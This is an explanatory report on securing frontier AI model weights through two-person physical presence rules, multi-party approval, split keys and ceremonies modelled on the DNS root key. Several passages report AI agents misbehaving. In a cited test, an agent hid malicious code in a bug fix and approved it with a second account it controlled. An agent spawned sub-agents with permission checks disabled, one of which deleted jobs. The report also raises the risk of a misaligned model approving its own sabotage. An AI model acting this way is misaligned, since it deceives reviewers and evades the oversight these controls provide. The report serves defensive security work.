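In a colocation cage, a developer can require two of its own people to be present whenever anyone opens the door. The developer still depends on the landlord's guards, and building staff may need to get in during a fire or a leak. In an ordinary cloud data centre, the developer doesn't employ the technicians or set their shifts, so it can't impose a two-person rule unless the cloud company agrees.

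RAND doubted in 2024 that a standard cloud service could provide the isolation required at SL4. On a plain reading, SL4 also excludes a cloud company's technicians as third parties. A developer aiming for SL4 would therefore need its own buildings or an unusual contract.

### The dispute over Anthropic and its hosts

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The security half of the standard is meant to protect the weights against theft by most attackers. These include criminal hackers, terrorist organizations and "corporate espionage teams", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), but not states that target Anthropic specifically or about ten other groups with state-level resources.

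In late 2025, a critic argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. The policy promised protection from corporate espionage and made no exception for the companies that host the model. Claude's weights were in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all compete with Anthropic in AI. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's team could alter the entry logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled. With unlimited access to the hardware, a competent team could then extract the weights.

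The critic thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Others thought that estimate was far too high, since the theft would be a serious crime and the company would lose more than it could gain. The critic replied that executives have taken similar risks before, as Volkswagen's did when they cheated on emissions tests.

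Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that ASL-3 protections cover every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, with no exception for cloud companies, but declined to discuss particular partners. A later reply referred to a change Anthropic had made to the policy in May 2025.

Before that change, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. It also excludes anyone a state has compromised. Anthropic explained that the dangers ASL-3 addresses come mainly from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of talking a model out of its safeguards) than through theft. It also said that the few employees able to steal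 the weights added little to the risk.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on who counts as an insider. The critic took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would be sophisticated insiders, and estimated that including the hosting companies would raise the number to 2,000 or 3,000. Another Anthropic employee thought it natural to include outsiders with authorized access, but doubted that thousands of people at the partners were authorized to access the weights. This employee could not explain why the policy referred to access to the systems rather than the weights, and promised to push for clearer wording.

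The difference matters for a cloud technician who replaces parts in these servers but has no permission to read the weights. If access to the machines makes someone an insider, the technician is a sophisticated insider and outside the standard's scope. If only permission to read the weights does, the technician is an outsider, and one working for a corporate espionage team would be within scope. In that case, Anthropic has to show that its defences work against someone standing beside the machine.

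A third participant argued that they would. Amazon designed its Nitro system, which runs its cloud servers, so that no employee can log in and read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

A lone technician in a well-designed cloud should not have the privileged access that the 2025 memory attacks needed. But a cloud company acting on its executives' orders may be able to arrange that access, because it also writes the software that keeps its staff out.

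A two-person rule would do little in the critic's scenario, because the executive could send two employees. It is more useful against a bribed technician, whom the cloud company also wants to stop.

### What Anthropic's policy covers now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but it doesn't settle how hosting staff count.

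The fullest recent definition is in the February 2026 Risk Report. There, Anthropic again puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with "insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights". Nothing in that wording limits it to Anthropic's employees, so it would seem to cover a cloud technician who works on the servers every day. (Anthropic published another edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in August, and anyone relying on the definition should check it there.)

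Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also appears to have changed. In 2025, it argued that the risks did not justify protecting against these insiders. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved so far. The second explanation is more useful to someone assessing the rule because in it Anthropic admits a gap in its security.

The February report lists ten notable security controls, including output limits and a requirement that a second employee approve access to the weights. None governs who may enter a data centre, although Anthropic removed some details from the public version. Earlier, in October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans to sweep its premises for intruders and hidden surveillance equipment, and to have testers try to break in. It didn't specify whether these measures would extend to a host's buildings.

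Version 3.4 goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. Once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research itself, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone. It also suggests that companies bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. A developer could then rent from a competitor without defending against that competitor's management, but would still have to worry about individual technicians.

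### Gaps in data centre standards

Customers who can't inspect a host's building often rely on certificates showing that an auditor has checked the company against a general security standard such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2. The Foundation for American Innovation compared the most widely used standards, including those two and NIST's catalogue, with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It found many of their controls still essential, but concluded that the standards weren't designed for AI training.

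Checkpoints are one of the main gaps in the standards, which don't sufficiently cover the systems that save and store them. A data centre could therefore pass an audit while too many people can reach a nearly finished model. The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system with strict access controls. It also wants developers to list weights and checkpoints explicitly among their critical assets, and a presence rule needs that list anyway.

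The foundation found that the standards rarely require enough protection against emanations, the signals that leak from running equipment, except in classified environments. It also warns that protecting the building's control systems, such as power and cooling, matters more when the attackers are states. The people who maintain those systems may never touch a server, so a developer has to decide whether the two-person rule applies to them.

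The foundation limited its analysis to training sites with one owner and one tenant. Inference in rented buildings is probably harder to secure, because several companies share the work and each may assume that another has covered a risk. IAPS, which drew on 21 experts, likewise puts weaknesses that fall between vendors among the most urgent to fix. It also noted that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. The SL5 task force's draft and NIST's SP 800-239 are steps towards one.

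### What to ask of a host

Some clouds already have stricter conditions. Claude Gov runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs at least a Secret clearance and must work from an accredited network. These conditions cover who can use the model, but they don't give Anthropic a say in who enters the building.

A developer that wants a two-person presence rule in a rented building has to negotiate for it. It would need machines not shared with other customers, in a separate room or cage, so that there is a specific door to guard. It should also ask for one of the two people to be its own employee or to work for a firm it chooses, so that the host can't give orders to both.

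The developer also needs evidence that the host is following the rule. The critic of Anthropic doubted that the company had cameras at its hosts' sites or entry logs that the hosts couldn't alter. A log that the host can edit is weak evidence that the host complied. Cameras and door sensors that send their data directly to the developer would be better, provided someone compares that data with the list of planned repairs.

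A large customer may be able to get these terms at a few sites, but probably not in every region where a cloud company sells its model. At the remaining sites, the customer must either accept the risk from people it can't supervise or keep its most capable models away.

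## Approval by several people inside the computer system

A developer that rents its machines may not control who has physical access to them, but it can still control what its own software lets people do with the weights. Multi-party authorization requires a second person to approve an action before the software allows it.

### From request to log

Suppose a researcher wants to copy a checkpoint to a second cluster. A careful system would handle this in five steps:

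1. The researcher files a request that names the file, the destination, the number of copies and the reason. It includes the file's hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Two colleagues read the request on their own machines. Each approves it with a separate hardware key, a small device that helps to prove its owner's identity.
3. A policy engine, a program that compares requests with the developer's rules, checks that both approvals belong to this exact request and come from two eligible people other than the researcher.
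4. The system grants permission for that one copy, and the grant expires after, say, 30 minutes.
5. The system adds the request, the approvals and the outcome to a log that nobody can edit.

The request has to be narrow, because colleagues who approved "administrator access to storage" would be agreeing to anything the researcher did in the next half hour. The expiry time limits what an intruder can do with a stolen grant. The log helps investigators only if an intruder can't delete entries, so RAND recommends that at SL4 the entries be sent through a one-way hardware link to a separate, isolated network.

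Developers count people differently. Under the two-party control that Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission then times out. This process takes two people in total, while the example above takes three. A policy that requires "two approvals" should specify whether the requester counts as one of the approvers.

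### Counting approvals in software or splitting the key

A policy engine can allow one kind of action and refuse another, but its administrator may be able to lower the number of required approvers from two to one, create a second account, or read the file directly from storage. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the approval of security-relevant code, for example by using a "force submit" feature or opening the files without the standard tools.

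A split key protects encrypted weights even from the administrator. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. To split a key among five people, a program treats the key as a number and picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number. It gives each person one point on the curve and then deletes the original key. Any three of the people can rebuild the key, because three points determine a parabola.

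For example, if the key is 7, the program might choose y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The five holders get the points (1, 12), (2, 21), (3, 34), (4, 51) and (5, 72). The first three can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders can't do this, because a parabola through their two points could cross the y-axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two points reveal nothing about the key.

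The number of holders required affects both theft and everyday use. The table assumes that each of the five holders independently has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year and a 10% chance of being unreachable at any moment. Both figures are illustrative.

| Holders required, out of five | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance that too few are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 0.001% |
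| 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 20 million | 8% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 41% |

Requiring three of five holders is a reasonable compromise on these assumptions. The theft figures understate the risk if the holders are friends or share a grievance, for the same reasons that two custodians may be compromised together.

When three holders combine their pieces of a split key, the whole key may exist briefly on one machine, and someone who controls that machine can copy it. More advanced methods avoid this by having each holder perform part of the decryption separately. However, no split key protects weights that a server has already decrypted, and servers still need to get their keys automatically when they restart. Split keys are therefore best suited to the archive, the backups and the key system's master key, while a policy engine handles daily requests.

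The developer could also lose pieces of the key. RAND's SL5 benchmark allows no other way to recover a key, so a developer that loses the key also loses the data. With a three-of-five split, the developer can lose two pieces and still open the file. It should then issue a new set, because if it lost a third piece it could never open the file again.

### Which actions need approval

Reading or copying the full weights is the obvious case for requiring approval by several people. At SL3, RAND recommends that several people approve each full copy, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. It also recommends fixing the number of copies in advance and allowing no more than 20 people the ability to make them.

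Requiring an executive's approval makes a senior person accountable for each copy, but the other approvers may defer to that person. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. An approval system can do that only if the executive cannot replace an approver who refuses.

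Changes to the code that handles the model also need approval, because a harmless-looking function can leak the weights. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight by its position in the file, which someone could run repeatedly to copy the whole model. At SL3, at least two people must approve updates to sensitive code, and security staff must review any sensitive action beforehand.

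SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to this code and putting it into use. RAND is concerned about an intruder who controls several employees' devices and uses them overnight to propose and approve a malicious change. The wait gives other people time to notice and block it, provided someone checks the list of pending changes.

Releasing a decryption key should have the same protection as copying the weights, since an attacker may already have an encrypted copy. Changes to the approval system, such as adding an approver or lowering the number of approvals required, should have that protection too. If one administrator can make those changes alone, that person effectively controls everything the system protects. RAND already counts configuration files that affect security as sensitive at SL2.

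The SL5 task force's draft leaves more of these choices to the developer. Its version of AC-3(2), the NIST control on dual authorization, requires organizations to define their own list of actions that need it, emphasizing the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. Thiergart and colleagues add that at least one SenL-5 custodian must help approve weight operations, though the other approver can apparently hold a lower level. The draft accepts either a split key or an approval workflow, although an administrator may be able to bypass the workflow.

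The draft also reduces how many decisions people must make about code. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, and every program must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. Reviewers can then examine a program once instead of approving each use.

A thief may still be able to split a theft into steps that each look acceptable. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually authorized operations on AI chips to extract data. People who approve one request at a time face a similar problem. Ten requests, each for a different tenth of the weights, might each seem reasonable to a different approver, so the policy engine should add up what each requester has already received.

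### What developers say they do

Anthropic said in 2025 that its newly announced ASL-3 protections involved more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorization for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, and allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on company devices. According to the accompanying report, Anthropic also required extra reviews for some code changes and required the companies hosting its models to have approval controls for model deployments.

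The people who would use this approval system are "sophisticated" insiders, whom the ASL-3 standard excludes from the threats it covers. Anthropic's report emphasizes that the control makes a single compromised user account less likely to expose the weights. The control may well stop some dishonest employees too, but Anthropic doesn't promise this in its standard.

The approval rule was still on Anthropic's list of ten controls in August 2026, along with hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval rule has exceptions. In 2025, the company had listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps.

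Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Someone with standing access may be able to use the weights without asking anybody. Removing that access means that more uses of the weights require a request, which a second person can refuse.

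In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic also set a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all its critical AI development and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. In the same document, Anthropic doubts that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years. If the weights stay on connected machines during that time, approvals and monitoring will have to stop attacks that isolation might have prevented.

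Other developers may have similar systems. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public material, including documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, to model a typical frontier developer. They assumed it had some combination of multi-party access controls, hardware keys and limits on outgoing data, but caution that some developers may not use all of these.

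### How Bybit's signers approved a theft

The best-documented failure of multi-party approval is the theft of more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. At least three people had to sign each transaction from the wallet that the thieves emptied. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes the theft as the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. Investigators attributed it to North Korea's Lazarus group.

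The attackers started at Safe{Wallet}, the company whose web page Bybit used to collect signatures. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), they compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens to bypass multi-factor authentication. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid attention.

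They then changed the web page's code so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer tried to approve a routine transfer, the page saved its details and sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet. After the person signed, the page restored the original details, so the next signer probably saw the same routine transfer. The signers had actually approved a transaction that replaced the program controlling Bybit's wallet with one the attackers had written.

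The signers had some chance to catch this. Their wallets received the real transaction, but much of it was hard for people to read. Rivas and colleagues identify one value that differed from the one in Bybit's usual transfers, but Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction with that value in January. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* quotes an expert who said the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on the hardware device.

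Adding a fourth or fifth signer would probably have made little difference, because they would have seen the same altered page. A developer's approval system could fail in the same way. Two approvers might see a request to copy weights to the company's own cluster, while the command they sign would send them to an attacker's server.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction on a separate, secure workstation. The signer calculates the transaction's hash there and compares it with the one shown on the hardware wallet. Someone approving access to model weights could check the command in the same way, using software that doesn't come from the main approval system. Ordinary hardware keys usually have no screen, so they can't show approvers what they are approving.

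Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed rules, and a simpler wallet without the feature the thieves used. A developer can apply both ideas. The machine that copies the weights could refuse any destination outside a short list, even if the request has every required signature. Changing the list would need separate approval and a waiting period.

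RAND's SL3 benchmark also includes frequently comparing the developer's security software with a protected reference copy, which could reveal that someone has altered the approval program. If the developer uses another company's online service for approvals, as Bybit did, it may have to rely on that company to do the comparison.

### Habit, duplicate accounts and emergency access

Approvers can also fail when the software works correctly. An approver with two hours a day for requests can spend six minutes on each of 20 requests, but only 36 seconds on each of 200. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the time for each review could shrink gradually as the number of code changes grows and the reviewers' total time stays the same. Meanwhile, exceptions accumulate, each for a sensible reason.

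A developer can test whether approvers check requests carefully by occasionally planting one that they should refuse and recording how many people approve it. If many do, sending them fewer requests is likely to help more than adding another approver, who may assume that the others have checked.

Another weakness is that approval systems count accounts rather than people. ai.rud.is describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which AI agents ran without their normal safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project on the live internet, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change.

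This trick would be harder inside a company that gives each employee one account and one hardware key than on an open-source site, where anyone may be able to register an account. But an intruder who controls two employees' laptops may be able to use both accounts. The approval system should therefore require a new touch of the hardware key for each approval, rather than trusting an already open session. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires hardware authentication either for every sensitive interaction or after a short interval, such as 60 seconds.

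Companies also build in ways to bypass approval in emergencies, when the second person may be asleep. An incident in Anthropic's August report, which ai.rud.is summarizes, shows how a bypass can spread. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover those agents, so the company discovered the problem only because of the deletions.

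In another case in that report, a setting turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters for outside contractors for about eleven months. It also turned off logging of what the filters would have flagged. Neither incident involved stolen weights, but both are reasons to ensure that an emergency bypass of the approval system can't also disable the log.

The safest emergency power is one that only reduces access. One person should be able to cut off an account or shut down a server immediately, because a mistake would only cause some downtime. Very few emergencies require one person to export the weights without approval. If a developer thinks one might, it can keep extra approvers on call instead of creating a way to bypass approval.

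### When AI agents write the requests and the code

Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Approval rules meant for code written by a colleague now often apply to changes that no person wrote and perhaps only one person has read closely.

Carlucci and colleagues warn that an agent's code comes with the agent's own explanation. A reviewer who reads the explanation tends to check whether the code does what the agent described, and may not ask what else it does. They argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as rushed ones. Over time, agents also write more of the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge new code. The researchers identified these dangers from public documents and haven't confirmed them inside a developer.

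AI can also help check code changes. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine code changes, and in August 2026 that it ran automated reviews before merging changes to its infrastructure code. An AI reviewer can read every line of every change, which people can't. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may make the same mistake twice, and a misaligned model might approve its own sabotage. The developer shouldn't count that review as a second person's approval.

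People can also overrule a correct warning. Anthropic found that automated monitors had flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Someone who sees many warnings about an approval request could make the same error, although Anthropic's reviewers weren't approving access to weights. The developer could require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a warning about the weights.

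AI agents make it harder to tell how many people made a decision. If an engineer's agent files a request and the engineer approves it, the system may record a requester and an approver even though only one person was involved. The policy engine should link each agent to the person responsible for it and require approval from somebody else. The approver should see the file, the destination and the amount of data, taken directly from the command, before reading the agent's explanation.

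Human approval is probably quite useful for requests to copy weights, because these can be rare and an approver can check the important facts in a few minutes. It is less useful for a code change of several thousand lines, where a single line could cause a leak. For such changes, an interface that can't output the weights gives better protection, whoever or whatever wrote the code that calls it.

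## Combining presence and approval in one procedure

If a developer runs the presence and approval rules as separate systems, the door opens for any two authorized people, whatever their reason for coming, and the approval software has no record of who is beside the machine. Tying both rules to the same request fixes this. Nobody enters without an approved request, the request lists what they may touch, and the machine they work on has no keys while they are there.

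| Attempt | Presence rule alone | Approval rule alone | Both, tied to one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder exports the weights with one stolen account | Unaffected | Stopped | Stopped |
| A technician goes in alone to pull a drive | Stopped | Unaffected | Stopped |
| Two colluding custodians go in together with no job to do | Unaffected | Unaffected | Delayed until they share a real job |
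| A technician sent to one server opens another | Stopped if the companion knows the job | Unaffected | Stopped if the companion checks the request |
| A technician hides a device in the right server during a real repair | Stopped if the companion notices | Unaffected | Stopped if the companion notices |

The last row is the hardest to improve, because an approved repair gives the attacker a good reason to have the server open.

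### Replacing a failed drive

Suppose a drive fails in a server that holds encrypted weights. A joint procedure could have seven steps:

1. A technician files a request that names the rack, the server, the slot, and the serial numbers of the failed drive and its replacement.
2. Two people outside the room compare the request with the server's fault report and approve it.
3. The key system stops releasing keys to that server. The server hands its work to other machines and shuts down.
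4. Two custodians from different roles go in, for example a hardware technician and a witness from the security team. The door opens only for those two together, only for this request and only for the next hour.
5. Both check the serial numbers. The technician swaps the drives, and the witness seals the old one in a numbered bag.
6. The server restarts and sends an attestation, the signed report on its hardware and software. The key system releases keys only if the report matches the approved configuration and both custodians have signed off the visit.
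7. The next day, someone who took no part compares the door log, the camera footage and the key system's log with the request.

In step 2, the approvers need evidence that didn't come from the technician. If they see only a form about a failed drive, they will probably approve any form that looks normal. The monitoring system should send them the fault report directly.

Step 3 has to come before anyone enters. A running server has readable weights in memory, and the memory attacks published in 2025 work on running machines. The server must also shut down, because blocking new keys doesn't remove the one it already has. Memory chips can keep some data briefly after losing power, which is a reason to wait a few minutes before opening the case.

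The other servers in the rack are still running, with their keys and weights in memory. Shutting down the whole row for every failed drive would be safer, but it would take far more machines out of service. A less disruptive option is to lock each server separately and have the witness watch the technician's hands.

In step 5, a label with the right serial number can be on the wrong drive. After restarting, the server can also report the new drive's number electronically, which gives the reviewer a second reading to compare. The bag's number goes into the log so that whoever destroys the old drive can confirm that it arrived.

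The attestation in step 6 covers the software and parts of the hardware. It would not reveal a transmitter hidden in a cable, and the TEE.fail researchers passed such checks with keys they had extracted. The witness should therefore look inside the server before the technician closes it and compare it with a photograph of an untouched one. Thiergart and colleagues also want the attestation checks to continue while the machine runs, with logs that reveal any tampering, so that a server whose software changes a week after the repair can lose its keys.

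### Why four people rather than two

If the same two people approve a visit and make it, a corrupt pair can invent a fault, approve their own request, take the drive and sign the record. If two people approve the visit and two others make it, two corrupt approvers have no accomplice in the room, and two corrupt custodians have to wait for a real fault before the approvers will let them in.

If each person independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, as assumed earlier, the chance that four particular people are all compromised is one in 100 million, compared with one in 10,000 for two. But that overstates the benefit, because a thief doesn't always need all four. Two corrupt approvers could send honest custodians to remove a working drive and ship it to the wrong address. Two corrupt custodians could wait for a real repair and take an extra drive.

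In both cases, the honest people or their systems still produce evidence. The honest custodians may report that the drive they removed looked fine, and the server next to the one being repaired records a missing drive. A thief who also controlled the approvers could explain that evidence away, so the reviewer in step 7 should be a fifth person.

The two people in the room should come from different roles because people on the same team usually have the same manager, who could order both to do something improper. A witness from the security team also has no interest in finishing the repair quickly. Only two of the five people need to be on site, and the approvers can cover several sites remotely.

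### A working precedent: the internet's root key

A similar procedure has protected one of the internet's most important cryptographic keys since 2010. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Entries in its top level, the root zone, carry digital signatures so that computers can detect forgeries. These signatures all depend on the root key signing key (KSK). IANA, the part of the internet names organization ICANN that manages the root zone, keeps copies of the key at two sites in the United States.

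The key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. About four times a year, staff and outsiders meet at one of the sites for a "key ceremony", in which they follow a written script to switch on a module and sign the next quarter's data. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people:

| Role | Number at a signing | What they do or control |
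|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Runs the ceremony and holds a guard key that every deposit box needs |
| Internal witness | 2 | Confirm that everyone followed the script |
| Safe controller | 2 | One opens the safe with the modules, the other the safe with the deposit boxes |
| Crypto officer | 3 of 7 | Each holds the key to a deposit box with credentials for activating the module |
| System administrator | 1 | Fixes technical faults |

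The crypto officers belong to the wider technical community and don't work for IANA or ICANN. They can't open any of the doors and need an escort throughout. The staff can open the doors, but can't normally activate the key without three officers. The drive procedure separates approvers from custodians in the same way.

IANA allows nobody to enter or stay alone in the ceremony room or the caged safe room inside it, so if one of two people leaves, the other must leave too. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN on all the officers' smartcards to 11223344 and publishes it. The PIN therefore adds no real protection, and security depends on who holds the cards and who is in the room.

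IANA requires four people in four different roles to service equipment from the safe, fewer than it requires for a signing. When a new module arrives, staff compare its serial number and the number on its sealed bag with details the manufacturer sent separately. Before a signing, participants can also check the data by having a representative they know read its hash over a speakerphone. Bybit's signers had no comparable check when they approved the altered transaction.

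#### The safe that would not open

The ceremony planned for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, California, was postponed because one of the safes would not open. Staff found the fault during maintenance the day before, and IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) stated that it posed no threat to the contents. According to a crypto officer's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), the manufacturer was phasing out the old locks, and one of them failed when staff tried to open it for the last time. A locksmith had to drill into the safe, which took two days instead of the expected few hours.

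Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, announced on the Saturday that the safe was open and the ceremony would start that evening. Three outside officers had been able to stay for it. Without them, IANA might have had to reconvene later or use its other site, the complete replica in Culpeper, Virginia, that ICANN's *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) mentions. The new signatures were for the quarter starting in April, so the delay of about three days did no harm.

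The COVID-19 pandemic made the next ceremony harder to arrange. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four outside officers sent their deposit box keys to staff, who acted for them. Employees therefore controlled both the doors and the officers' credentials during that ceremony, which the usual roles prevent. The Register (2020) reported that staff would sign nine months of data instead of three, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible. Signing more data also spared IANA from repeating the exception every quarter.

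IANA still plans for such problems, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) covers the loss of the sites or the crypto officers. Today, IANA can sign further ahead than usual only if the separate company that maintains the root zone agrees and executives at both organizations approve.

A smaller fault occurred at a later ceremony, when two USB drives failed only days after staff had tested them, according to ICANN's *KSK Ceremony 52 Debrief Notes*. Staff used spares kept inside the facility. A drive request should likewise name an approved spare, or the two custodians may be tempted to fit any drive they have at hand.

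These cases show that the ceremonies can survive broken equipment and absent people. They don't show how well the ceremonies would stop a thief.

#### Why the root key is easier to guard

IANA can prepare signatures in advance. One ceremony produces nine sets, each valid for 21 days, which together cover a quarter, and the key can then go back into the safe. A developer can't prepare a model's answers in advance, so the weights have to stay loaded on running machines. RAND points out that commercial models usually need to be available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate them.

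IANA also holds only about four signings a year, while a large site with ten failed drives a day would need the drive procedure 3,650 times a year. The site could group each day's repairs into one visit, but the witness would then have a longer list to check.

IANA also has a plan for replacing the root key if somebody compromises it, the *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025). The replacement would be disruptive, but a stolen key would eventually stop being useful, whereas a stolen copy of the weights would keep working.

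A full ceremony with outsiders and a script is therefore too slow for everyday repairs. It suits rare events, such as creating the key system's master key or making another full copy of the weights.

### Making a new full copy

Suppose a developer wants a copy of the weights at a second site and has to send it on physical media, as Thiergart and colleagues would require for transfers above the output limit. The request now lists the file's hash, the destination and the serial number of every storage device. A senior executive also approves it, as RAND recommends for full copies.

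The biggest change is to step 3. The developer can't withdraw the source machine's keys before the visit, because the machine needs them to read the weights and re-encrypt them under a new key. To reduce the danger, two custodians can connect blank media, lock the rack and leave. The export then runs in an empty room, and the custodians return to collect the media after the developer has withdrawn the keys.

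The journey needs its own rules, and IANA's rules for moving new keys between its sites are a useful model. Staff in trusted roles carry the encrypted copies in sealed, numbered bags. If pieces of a temporary key must also be moved, IANA divides them among several people so that no single courier can rebuild the key. IANA also advises couriers not to travel as a group, and all of them check the bags on arrival.

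IANA doesn't start using a new key until every copy is in its safe. If staff lose track of a package in transit, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it. A developer can't abandon its weights like that, but it can abandon the key that encrypts one copy. Each copy of the weights should therefore have its own new key, which stays at the first site until the package arrives. If the package goes missing for an hour, the developer destroys that key and starts again. Whoever took the package would then have only unreadable data, provided nobody had copied the key beforehand.

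At the destination, two other custodians check the bags and the file's hash. They then add the copy to the inventory and wipe or destroy the media, so that the transfer leaves only one new copy.

### An emergency at night

A drive that fails at 3 a.m. is rarely an emergency, because other machines can take over the server's work and it can stay off until morning.

If there is a coolant leak or a fire, the person on duty cuts off the keys to the affected row without needing approval. Firefighters or building staff then go in without submitting a request or waiting for a second custodian. A guard follows as soon as it is safe and notes who went where.

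The developer needs a way to open the doors if the badge system fails. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025) requires every door to have an ordinary keyed lock for such cases, and using a key always triggers an alarm. The building's operator holds one key, and the other is in a sealed bag in secure storage nearby. The electronically controlled doors stay locked during a power failure, so a developer that copies this procedure must make sure people can still get out.

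After the emergency, two approvers send two custodians to inspect every machine the visitors could have reached, and the row gets no keys until the inspection is finished. This may keep the machines off for hours, but if they restarted automatically, a thief could cause a leak, walk in with the repair crew and plant a device.

A developer will be more tempted to make an exception for an outage that affects customers, and RAND warns about attackers who disrupt a service so that staff will break the rules. Approvers in another time zone can handle the request within minutes, so the developer shouldn't need to skip them. If getting two custodians to the site causes the delay, using spare capacity elsewhere is better than letting one person in alone.

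IANA treats any unplanned event during a ceremony as an incident, and a developer could treat every emergency entry the same way. If emergency entries happen every month, either the normal procedure is too slow or somebody has found a way around it.

### Signs of failure and how to test for them

The records from step 7 can contain signs of several kinds of failure. Most of these signs also have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to ask questions rather than proof of theft.

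| Sign | Possible innocent cause | Staged test |
|---|---|---|
| An entry without a request | An emergency | Two testers with valid badges try the door with no request |
| A request without an entry | A cancelled job | Cancel an approved job without telling the reviewer |
| The same two people together unusually often | Night shifts or holidays | Schedule one pair together repeatedly for a month |
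| A second person who only signs | Both sign at the end, on one tablet | Supply a drive whose serial number is one digit wrong |
| A person on camera who isn't in the door log | A faulty badge reader | Add a harmless fake user to the door system |

**Entries without a request** need an immediate response. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires notice before anyone enters and treats an entry without it as an intrusion. The monitoring company contacts the building's security staff, who must remove anyone inside or call the police. If the door opens for the testers, the developer should measure how long the response takes. The standard that Thiergart and colleagues adapt for their Red Zones allows five minutes for a response where sensitive material is in the open, and 15 where it is locked in approved containers.

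**Requests without an entry** are easier to overlook because nothing seems to have happened, but someone may have deleted the door record or followed another pair through the door. An attacker might also have wanted the server to shut down and restart.

A technician and a witness who often visit together may be planning something, or may like the same shifts. Suppose ten technicians and ten witnesses make 250 visits a year, with one of each paired at random for every visit. Each of the 100 possible pairs would average 2.5 visits together. The chance that at least one pair would reach ten is only about one in 40, so ten joint visits would justify checking who drew up the schedule.

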